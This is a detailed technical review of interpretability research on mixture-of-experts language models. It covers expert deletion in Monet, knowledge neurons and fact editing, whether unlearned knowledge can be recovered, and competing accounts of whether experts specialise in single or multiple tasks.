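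The comparison with Llama is the fairest, because the two models are about the same size and were trained on the same text. Monet lost slightly more in the target domain and much less elsewhere, which is evidence that its experts separate subjects better than a dense model's neurons do. However, Park and colleagues deleted nearly three times as large a share of units in Llama as in Monet. The evidence would be stronger if they had deleted Llama's neurons in order of specialisation until its target score had fallen as far as Monet's, and then compared the damage to other domains.

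A selection method can score low on side effects just by choosing units whose deletion has little effect on anything. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) found this in models that process both images and text. Of the methods it compared, the one that disturbed other knowledge least was also less effective at suppressing the target knowledge, which suggests that the neurons it selected were not closely tied to any particular knowledge.

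### Programming languages

Deleting experts has much larger effects on code. Park and colleagues trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model, CodeMonet, on code in about 86 programming languages. They chose language experts the same way as domain experts and tested six languages by running the programs the model wrote. The score, pass@100, is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes all its tests. Guessing would score close to zero, so the scores need no correction for chance.

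| Language | Experts deleted | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.64 | 1.06 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.17 | 1.55 | −1.1 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 16.97 | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.74 | 8.37 | −1.8 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 27.39 | 12.19 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.40 | 21.33 | −1.4 |

The paper's most impressive result is that deleting under 4% of the model's experts almost completely stopped it from writing working Python, while its performance in other languages barely changed. JavaScript is the exception, since it lost the most experts but its performance fell the least.

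It is less clear what the model lost. Park and colleagues print three of its attempts at Python problems after the deletion. In one, it writes a shell script that starts a database and a web server. In another, asked for a function that returns the length of a string, it writes a C-style main program that calls such a function. In the third, it adds another usage example and then a copyright notice. The model seems to no longer continue the prompts in Python, and a program in the wrong language fails every test, even if the model still has the knowledge to solve the problem.

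The published examples of Python experts fit this reading. Expert 32,766 responds to the word "from" at the start of import statements, and expert 14,661 to the quotation mark and full stop before a call such as `.format`. A model that can't produce these tokens can't write much Python, but they are surface details of the language. Asking the model to translate Python into Java after the deletion, or to choose the correct output of a Python program from several options, would test whether more is missing. If it could still do both, the deletion would have removed the ability to write Python but left much of the ability to understand it.

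### Toxic text

For toxicity, Park and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet on toxic prompts and calculated the correlation between each expert's routing probability and the text's toxicity, as scored by an automatic classifier. They deleted all experts whose correlation exceeded a threshold. Then they gave the model 1,200 challenging prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and generated 25 short completions for each.

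| Experts deleted | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Toxicity of the worst completion, on average | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.795 | 0.478 |
| 1.0% | 90.9% | 0.767 | 0.479 |
| 4.1% | 76.8% | 0.657 | 0.478 |
| 14.4% | 56.4% | 0.552 | 0.467 |

Deleting 4.1% of the experts reduced toxicity without lowering the average over eight benchmarks, but more than three quarters of the prompts still produced something toxic. Deleting 14.4% reduced toxicity further but lowered the MMLU score from 0.352 to 0.337, a loss of about 15% of the model's margin above chance. On ToxiGen, a second test, deleting 5.4% of the experts reduced the score for hateful prompts from 0.642 to 0.504 and lowered benchmark performance by half a point.

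The four "toxic" experts that Park and colleagues show have correlations of 0.32 to 0.35 with toxic text. One responds to "idiot", but also to "idolatries". Another responds to "damn", mostly in friendly phrases such as "so damn good", and a third to the asterisks in censored swear words. The fourth responds to diseases, cancers and infections, largely in health advice about herbs and vitamins. It may also be active when people use illness as an insult, but either way its correlation with toxic text was enough to mark it for deletion.

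Most of these experts deal with words, and the printed completions suggest that deleting them changed vocabulary more than content. In one example, the original completion describes a sexual assault and scores 0.86 for toxicity. With 1% of the experts deleted, the model describes the victim being kicked and stomped on, and the score falls to 0.51 although the text is still about an assault. Park and colleagues also did not delete an equal number of randomly chosen experts for comparison, so general damage to the model's fluency might explain some of the drop.

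### Knowledge neurons

Researchers were already trying to find and switch off individual facts several years before Monet. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" in BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. They gave each neuron the score

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

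Here $\bar w$ is the neuron's usual activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $w$. The integral adds up the small changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to $\bar w$, so the score equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the drop in probability that switching off that neuron alone would cause.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most of its paraphrases. This left about four of the model's 36,864 neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

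The neurons were chosen because switching them off lowered the probability, so the 29% drop is less informative than it seems. Two other findings are better evidence of what the neurons do. On sentences from the web, their average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both halves of the fact, compared with 0.019 when the text was only about its subject. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, whereas facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Some "Dublin" neurons may therefore be neurons for capitals in general.

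Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search. By the standard used to say that neurons store facts, BERT also "stores" grammatical number in these two neurons.

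But the model still got the grammar right. Switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of its choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Switching them off also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to. Niu and colleagues infer that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice. Their result is a reason for caution about measurements like the 29% drop, because a clear change in probability may leave nearly all the answers unchanged. This criticism applies less to Monet's results, because Park and colleagues measured correct answers and working programs.

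Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome, but when a sentence began with "Ottawa", it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada. After an edit that made the model say people with a toothache see a lawyer, it still said people with "tooth pain" see a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model could store a fact separately for each direction and each wording, and the edit would then have changed only one copy. Either way, changing the answer to one form of a question shows little about the other forms.

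### Editing a fact where it isn't

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether being able to change a fact by editing part of a model shows that the fact was stored there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time to see where that brings the answer back. They then used the editing method ROME to edit each fact in different layers.

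In every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, their edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. The success of an edit was almost unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

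This is a serious problem for using successful edits to show where a fact is stored, but a less serious one for using deletions. ROME writes something new into the model, and a strong enough new signal can override the old fact from many places. Deleting an expert adds nothing, so if the answer disappears, the expert helped produce it. Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts and found that tracing was no better a guide to where this would work. However, their method optimised weights to make the right answer unlikely, which can create a new signal against the answer without removing the old one.

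Deleting experts also has side effects. Setting their routing weights to zero makes the layer's total output unusually small on tokens that relied on them, and later layers may handle this small output badly. Replacing each deleted expert's output with its average over ordinary text would reduce this problem.

### Backups and bottlenecks

A model can also store the same fact in several places. Suppose two experts each add 2 to the score of the correct answer, and the only other answer scores 1. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

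| Experts present | Score of correct answer | Probability of correct answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.95 | Correct |
| Either one | 2 | 0.73 | Correct |
| Neither | 0 | 0.27 | Wrong |

Suppose two experts each hold enough to answer a question. A researcher who deletes one at a time and counts correct answers will see no effect from either deletion. Measuring the probability of the correct answer would reveal the effect, unless the second expert became active only when the first was missing. Monet could in principle behave like this, because deleting an expert changes the vector that later routers receive, and they may then select different experts. So when Monet keeps 70% of its above-chance score in biology after experts are deleted, the remaining knowledge may always have been outside those experts, or other experts may hold copies of what the deleted ones held.

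The opposite error is to conclude that an expert stores knowledge when it only helps the model reach it. An early expert might only join the pieces of the word "mitochondrion" into something later layers can recognise. Deleting it would ruin every answer about mitochondria, even if all the facts about them were stored in later layers. Restoring the later layers' original activations after the deletion would help tell the two cases apart, because a recovered answer would show that those layers could still supply the facts.

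A deletion like Park and colleagues' therefore supports the claim that, on the tested questions, the biology experts together helped the model answer correctly, and helped more with biology than with other subjects. To show that biology is stored in these experts, one would also need to show that the rest of the model cannot supply the answers, however the questions are worded and after any reasonable attempt to recover them.

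### Bringing deleted knowledge back

The hardest of these conditions to meet is the last. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Call the answer $Y$, the trained weights $\theta$ and the unlearning procedure $U$. The information is gone only if

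$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

which means that nobody could learn anything about the answer by examining the weights after unlearning. Nobody can check this directly, so they use an attack. They take a set of unrelated facts, make the model unlearn all of them, and split the set in two. They retrain the model on one part and test it on the other. Knowing when one event happened doesn't help anyone guess the date of another, so if the untrained facts come back, they must still have been in the weights.

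Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and questions about dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For three common unlearning methods, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts the model had learned in its main training. That figure includes lucky guesses, but even allowing for them, most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 53%, which is 79% of the way from the 25% expected by guessing to the original score.

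They also found that facts added by a short extra round of training were easier to remove permanently than facts from the main training. Tests that plant artificial facts and then delete them may therefore make a deletion method look more effective than it is. Using a simple classifier to look for the knowledge in the activations isn't a reliable check either. After one of the methods was applied, such classifiers detected little of the knowledge, but other researchers could still get the answers out with specially written prompts.

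Deeb and Roger tested methods that retrain the weights, whereas Park and colleagues switch experts off, so the 88% figure does not carry over to Monet. There is still reason to suspect that Monet's deletions leave knowledge behind, because composed experts share their parts. Deleting one expert leaves both of its parts in use in other pairs. A part goes out of use only if the deletion covers its whole row or column of the grid.

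The biology deletion removed an average of about 6,600 experts from each group's grid of 262,144, about as many as 13 full rows hold. If those experts cluster in a few rows and columns, deleting the shared parts would be a cleaner experiment, and the parts would be better candidates than the pairs for where knowledge of biology sits. If the experts are scattered, nearly all the parts used for biology are still there.

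Park and colleagues do not report a retraining test, but one would be easy to design. After deleting the biology experts, researchers would retrain the model on some biology facts, keeping those experts switched off, and then test it on unrelated biology facts. They would give the same retraining to the intact model and to a model that had never seen biology text, to show how much the retraining teaches by itself. If the model with deleted experts still could not recall the unrelated facts, the case that those experts had stored them would be much stronger. Researchers could check the test on models trained from the start to confine a subject to chosen parameters, because they would know in advance where the knowledge was supposed to be.

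## What neurons and experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models respond to

Monet is a research model. The mixture-of-experts (MoE) models in everyday use typically have between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and their builders chose the design to save computation. If each expert in these models had a single job, nobody would need to train a special model to get interpretable parts. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts mostly do have a single job, while Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that each expert handles a mixture of unrelated topics. Both teams studied the small open model OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers of 64 experts and runs eight experts per layer on each token.

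### Finding a concept with one neuron

*The Expert Strikes Back* starts with neurons, using a method called k-sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations, and a k-sparse probe can use only $k$ neurons. To test for superscripts in mathematical text, for example, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them superscripts. For each neuron $j$, with activation $h_j$, they computed the gap between its averages on the two halves:

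$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{superscript}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{other}]\,\big|.$$

They trained the probe on three quarters of the tokens, using only the $k$ neurons with the largest gaps, and tested it on the remaining tokens. If the probe works well with $k=1$, one neuron is enough to detect the concept, but if it needs 64 neurons, the concept is spread across many neurons.

The researchers did this for 58 concepts in 12 models, six dense and six MoE. The concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 elements of program code and 10 properties of strings, such as containing a digit. MoE models scored higher in all four categories, and their lead was largest at $k=1$, where many of their neurons came close to a perfect score. Size does not explain the lead, because OLMoE beat the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses about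 seven times as many parameters on each token. Sparser routing was also associated with better scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of its 128 experts per layer, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

Several features of the design favour the MoE models, though. The probe for an expert uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. The researchers chose this because they wanted to know how an expert represents its own inputs, but it limits what a high score means. If an expert receives a tenth of all superscripts, one of its neurons could score perfectly even though the expert never receives the other nine tenths.

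Filtering the tokens also changes the share of positive examples. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe that labels every example positive has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive examples. That is 0.67 for a balanced sample, but 0.95 if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are superscripts. The researchers do not mention rebalancing the sample after filtering.

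For each concept, the reported score is also the best one found in the whole model. A dense model offers one candidate per layer, and an MoE model offers one per expert:

| Model | Active experts | Candidates | Average test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 78 |

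The last column assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly. The best score is more likely to be partly due to luck when there are more candidates and smaller test sets. Sparser models have both, so selecting the best score could account for part of the trend. Selection is unlikely to explain near-perfect scores on most of the concepts, but an easy control would be to divide a dense model's neurons and tokens at random into groups as small as the experts' and report the best group's score.

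The most important limitation is that the probe tests whether a neuron detects a concept, not whether it also responds to others. The LaTeX examples all came from scientific papers, so the sample would contain almost no Korean, and a neuron that responded to both superscripts and Korean text would pass. The probing results therefore show that MoE models contain good detectors for many formal properties of text, but not that their neurons are monosemantic.

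### Labelling whole experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* extends these results to experts, arguing that if most of an expert's neurons each represent one concept, and the router sends the expert a coherent family of inputs, then the expert as a whole should have a coherent function. The paper relies on earlier studies of routing for the claim about coherent inputs, which Lasy and colleagues dispute. Without that claim the argument fails, because an expert could consist of a thousand neurons that each represent a single concept unrelated to the others.

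The researchers labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two larger models. The router's choice of an expert does not guarantee that the expert does much, so they ranked texts by the size of what the expert writes,

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert,$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight and $E_i(x)$ the expert's output. For each expert, they took the 40 snippets of text with the highest peaks. They gave 20 of these to a language model, along with the tokens that the expert's output favoured, and asked for a label of 3 to 12 words. The language model then used the label to separate 10 of the remaining snippets from 10 that had activated other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and scores were higher in models with sparser routing.

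Some labels are very narrow. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes the terminology of role-playing games. Other labels count against the claim that each expert has one job. The label for one expert in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B covers both the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions, and the label for another covers both fragments of Latin species names and the word "created" in Wikipedia metadata. Many experts in OLMoE's early layers have labels along the lines of "mid-word tokens in proper nouns and technical terms", which are too similar to tell the experts apart.

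The paper also examines five labels that failed. One expert's label described verbs of achievement and overcoming, such as "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert is also active before "pull", "do" and "call", and the label scored 0.18. Another expert's label described completing abbreviations, because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.", but it also completes "Answers" from "An", "jungle" from "j" and the web address npr.org from "n". These could count as one task (finishing a string from its first piece) or as several unrelated ones, depending on how broadly a task is defined.

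The researchers also tested the labels on new sentences. From each expert's label alone, a language model wrote 20 short texts, each with a trigger word the expert should act on and a target word it should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". For 30 experts in OLMoE, the researchers ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. On most texts, the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. On texts written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80% of the time.

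Both numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Only eight of OLMoE's experts run on each token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. An expert picked at random would not run on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is roughly what chance predicts. There is stronger evidence that the labels predict routing on new text: the router consistently chose the labelled experts on texts that matched their labels, compared with one time in eight by chance. The paper calls this causal evidence, but the test did not remove any experts, so it cannot show whether the model needed them to predict the target.

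### One narrow task or several

*The Expert Strikes Back* concludes that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks. Experts in early layers join pieces of words, those in middle layers continue phrases after words such as "and", and some in late layers close brackets. The paper rejects both sides of a long disagreement over whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens and bits of syntax.

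To support this with numbers, the researchers grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens. They did this at several grains, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, one of which contains words about bees and honey. For each expert, they compared the distribution $P$ of the tokens it promotes over these clusters with the layer's average $Q$:

$$S = \tfrac12 D(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

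Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is 0 if the expert's distribution matches the layer's average and 1 if the two do not overlap. In the late layers, scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as strong support for the view that experts handle narrow tasks.

As a simplified example of what such a rise can mean, suppose a layer spreads its output evenly over 10 broad groups, each containing 500 narrow clusters.

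| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 groups | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one broad group | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One narrow cluster | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Three narrow clusters from different groups | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Ten narrow clusters, one from each group | 0 | 0.99 |

An expert that specializes in a broad domain scores the same at both levels of granularity, so the rise in OLMoE is good evidence that its experts don't specialize this way. But the rise is steepest for experts with several unrelated specialities, so the measurement fits experts that each handle several narrow tasks at least as well as it fits experts that each handle one.

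### Why an expert might mix topics

Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more narrow topics, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are. They defend the superposed specialisation hypothesis, under which an expert's micro-domains are largely unrelated.

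One of their arguments extends the idea of superposition from neurons to experts. Two topics can share an expert's neurons with little confusion if they rarely come up on the same token, as with injuries and electronic components. Related topics, such as anatomy and diseases, often come up on the same token, so a router should separate them and put unrelated topics together to reduce interference. The argument does not account for the fact that related topics can often use the same computation, which a model that separates them may have to learn several times.

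Their other argument is that load balancing mixes subjects within each expert. Ordinary MoE training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly, similar to Monet's uniformity loss. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, a router that sent all the medical text to one expert would overload it. The penalty therefore pushes the router to spread medical tokens over many experts, and to do the same with legal tokens in another batch, so each expert ends up with some of both. The argument depends on small batches. OLMoE's batches contained four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument applies to it only if the penalty was computed on smaller portions of each batch.

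### Counting the topics

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as stand-ins for micro-domains. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that runs 4 of its 32 experts per layer on each token. An expert runs if its routing score beats $\tau_i$, the $k$th-highest score among the other experts, where $k$ is the number of experts that run. With $s_i(x)$ as the expert's own score, its margin is

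$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x).$$

A feature with strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$ contributes roughly $z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$ to this margin. Lasy and colleagues looked for features that contribute much more when the expert runs than when it does not, and kept the top 20 for each expert. They had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it, sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

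If an expert had a single domain, they argue, the count would be 1. If the features were a random selection from 50 equally large clusters, it would average

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

The averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues also print the description of one randomly chosen gpt-oss-20b expert, which responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to "diode" and "resistor".

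A prediction of 1 is too strict, because the average expert in both models handles an eighth of all tokens. Even if the experts divided the 50 clusters neatly, each would need to cover about six. The measured averages match those expected from drawing 20 features evenly from 14 or 15 clusters. So the experts seem to mix topics more than a neat division would require, but much less than they would by chance.

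The count also depends on the SAE and on how one sorts its features. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, so if two experts both respond to medical text, the rule divides the medical features between them and may fill the rest of their lists with features for other subjects. The SAE for OLMoE's last layer misses 22% of the variation in the activations, compared with 6% or less in the three earlier layers they studied. More fundamentally, the clusters group features by subject, and an expert might do the same thing with several subjects. Features for LaTeX subscripts, chemical formulas and function calls could fall into three clusters even if the expert only closes brackets in all of them.

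They support the count with two other findings. First, their predictions of the routing improved when they allowed more active SAE features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 rose from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. This is weak evidence for mixing, because SAEs often split a concept into many features, so detecting even a single concept could require many of them. Second, most of gpt-oss-20b's experts received text from each source in the Pile, a large collection that includes code, court opinions and scientific papers, at about that source's share of the collection. This is evidence against experts that specialize in broad fields, but *The Expert Strikes Back* rejects that idea too.

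The remaining disagreement is about whether an expert has one narrow task or many. Lasy and colleagues accept that others have found experts that fire mainly on one language, or that control whether a model refuses a request. They reply that these findings show that an expert is involved in a task, not that it does nothing else. They also cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes more monosemantic with many more experts.

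### Two accounts of the same experts

Lasy and colleagues re-ran the labelling method of *The Expert Strikes Back* on OLMoE, with the original prompt but a different test. They tested each label on 15 passages in which the router had chosen the expert and 85 in which it never had. The 15 could be any such passages, not just the expert's strongest snippets. The labels' average F1 was 0.31, while a table of the tokens that each expert most often receives scored 0.34. For 19% of the experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. Their own method, which builds a longer description from 45 SAE features, scored 0.60.

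The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, partly because a balanced test raises a label's score and partly because the new test used a stricter standard for a match. But the choice of passages probably matters most. The original method processed two million tokens of text in about 62,500 snippets. On average, OLMoE's router sends 250,000 of those tokens to any one expert. The label came from the 40 snippets with the strongest outputs, less than 0.1% of the total.

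Suppose 1% of an expert's tokens are LaTeX, and its output has strength 5 on those and strength 1 on the rest. The 40 strongest snippets will all be LaTeX, so a label about LaTeX will fit them perfectly, even though LaTeX accounts for only about 5% of the expert's total output.

Expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE has a label about closing LaTeX environments, with an F1 of 1.0. With 5,000 clusters, it scored 0.349 for the tokens it promotes but only 0.065 for the tokens it receives. *The Expert Strikes Back* explains that the expert receives all kinds of tokens. The role-playing expert receives mostly common words such as "and" and "into". At least for these two experts, the paper's measurements support Lasy and colleagues' claim that an expert's inputs can span many topics. Neither paper establishes what such experts do with inputs that don't fit their labels.

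To help settle whether each expert has one task or several, one could fix its label in advance, take a random sample of all the tokens the router sends it, and replace its output on each token with its average output. The model's predictions should get worse mainly on tokens that fit the label if the expert has one task, and also on unrelated topics if it has several.

Damage on unrelated topics would not prove that the tasks differ, because the same operation might be useful in all of them. One would also need to compare what the expert promotes in each topic. An expert that promotes closing brackets in chemistry, code and LaTeX has one task, while an expert that promotes brackets in LaTeX and names of injuries in medical notes has two. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need.

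### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace specialisation to something more basic. The router's vectors for the experts form the rows of a matrix $W$, so for two tokens with hidden states $h$ and $h'$ (the vectors that enter the layer), the scores differ by

$$Wh - Wh' = W(h - h').$$

If tokens' hidden states are close together, their router scores must be too, so the tokens tend to go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this that accounts for the directions in which hidden states vary most, and confirm it in five models. Biology texts use similar experts because their hidden states are similar, and that similarity comes from how the whole model arranges its representations.

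They describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar use of experts. Their measurements support only sufficiency, since tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes did not. This happens for the same reason as in a neuron that responds to one direction. An expert's router vector can point halfway between the directions for diodes and bruises and score both equally. A linear router therefore gives similar hidden states similar scores, but it can also send unrelated topics to one expert. This geometry is compatible with both of the hypotheses that Lasy and colleagues distinguish.

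Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also report a result relevant to the load-balancing argument. Each hidden state can be written as $h = \mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is shared by all tokens and $\xi$ is specific to each token. If $\mu$ raised some experts' scores more than others, it would push every token toward the same experts. The balancing penalty therefore trains the router to keep $\mu$ from favoring some experts over others. The router in gpt-oss-20b suppressed the shared direction in deeper layers, but the router in Trinity-Mini did not. Trinity-Mini's developers balanced the experts without such a penalty, although the model's training also differed in other ways.

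This may explain an earlier finding by Qiu and colleagues that models lose their specialisation by topic when the load-balancing penalty is applied to small portions of a batch. What the tokens have in common then changes from one portion to the next, so the router cannot settle on informative directions. If so, load balancing can break up topics, as Lasy and colleagues argue, but only when the penalty is applied this way.

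The rest of the paper gives reasons to doubt that people can interpret routing at all. One experiment compared which experts three MoE models used to process solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 different models. For each solution, the comparison covered the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. This result fits better with experts that deal with wording and notation than with experts that hold knowledge of particular problems, because each model has its own style and all the solutions are about mathematics.

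In another experiment, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts in the late layers of gpt-oss-20b. The two patterns diverged only once the model began to write its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the model's loss by less than 10% on prompts alone, but substantially on prompts and answers together. The researchers suspect that these layers are already preparing the first words of the reply, which are the same whatever the question. They did not find a comparable overlap in a model without special training in reasoning.

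*The Expert Strikes Back* and Lasy and colleagues both labelled experts on ordinary documents. Such labels may be incomplete or misleading, because an expert might have a different role, or a much more important one, while the model is composing an answer.

Models also differ in how much routing depends on individual tokens. Lasy and colleagues predicted the router's choices from only the current token and the one before it. In a middle layer of OLMoE, these predictions had an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for predictions from SAE features. In gpt-oss-20b, the token-based predictions had an F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.73 for SAE features. Researchers may disagree about whether experts respond to tokens or to meanings partly because they are describing different models.

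### Experts that work on every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts, which they call a "standing committee", receives most of the routing weight regardless of subject. They sorted MMLU's subjects into nine domains and calculated each expert's average routing weight in each domain, for OLMoE and two other models. They then listed the most heavily used experts in each domain and compared the lists for each pair of domains, dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. The average was 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE's lists have eight experts each, and sharing seven gives 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains share seven or all eight. After reading examples more closely, they suggest that the committee's members handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supply knowledge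 of particular subjects.

By default, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Exam prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, such as with the word "Answer". If theirs did, the overlap could come mostly from the shared ending. Late layers are also likely to be preparing a reply at the end of a prompt, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated prompts can use nearly identical experts there. The result is decent evidence that some experts are used for every subject, but it probably exaggerates how similar the routing is over a whole text.

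An expert that is active on every subject is not necessarily polysemantic. For example, an expert whose only task was to predict the word after "of" would be active on both biology and law texts. Sorting tokens by school subject cannot detect this kind of specialization.

### Neurons for a domain, spread over mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, try to reconcile the two sides by going back to neurons. They score neuron $i$ in expert $e$ on the texts of a domain by the total size of what it writes:

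$$I = \lVert v_i\rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_e(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector, $a_i(t)$ its activation on token $t$, and $p_e(t)$ the expert's routing weight, which is zero if the expert does not run. They did this in six models, including a version of OLMoE, for nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each have one group for free writing and one for multiple-choice questions, and code has a single group.

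For each group, they listed the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, which is 4,096 neurons in OLMoE. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random lists. The models therefore use recognisably different neurons for different kinds of text.

"Kind of text" includes format as well as subject. Within one field, the lists for free writing and for multiple-choice questions shared only about 35% of their neurons, averaged over several list lengths. The two samples from each group also came from the same few datasets, so some of the agreement between them may reflect the datasets' style. Repeating the comparison with medical texts from a source not used to make the lists would show how much of the overlap is due to the medical subject matter.

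Routing alone does not explain the overlap. If the router sends medical text to certain experts, neurons from those experts will fill both medical lists, and some will match by chance. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap this would produce if the neurons within each expert were selected at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the lists share particular neurons within the experts as well as the experts themselves.

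Zhou and colleagues then looked at neurons that appeared on only one group's list, and called an expert enriched for a group if it held more of that group's neurons than its size would predict. In OLMoE, about 17% of experts were enriched for a typical group, and they held 72% of its exclusive neurons. On new text, these experts' share of the routing was 13.5 percentage points larger for their own group than for the others. This measurement used all the tokens of each text, so it qualifies the finding of a standing committee in the same model. Part of the link between enrichment and routing arises because experts that run more often also write more in total. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation fell but stayed positive in all six models.

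On their account, an expert contains neurons for several domains but more for some than for others. That would explain why some researchers find experts that respond more to one domain, while others look for experts with clear boundaries and find none. It also fits the superposed hypothesis better than the idea that each expert has one function. But these domains are very broad, so the result is weak evidence about single concepts. A neuron on the medical list might respond only to drug names, or to both drug names and Dutch surnames.

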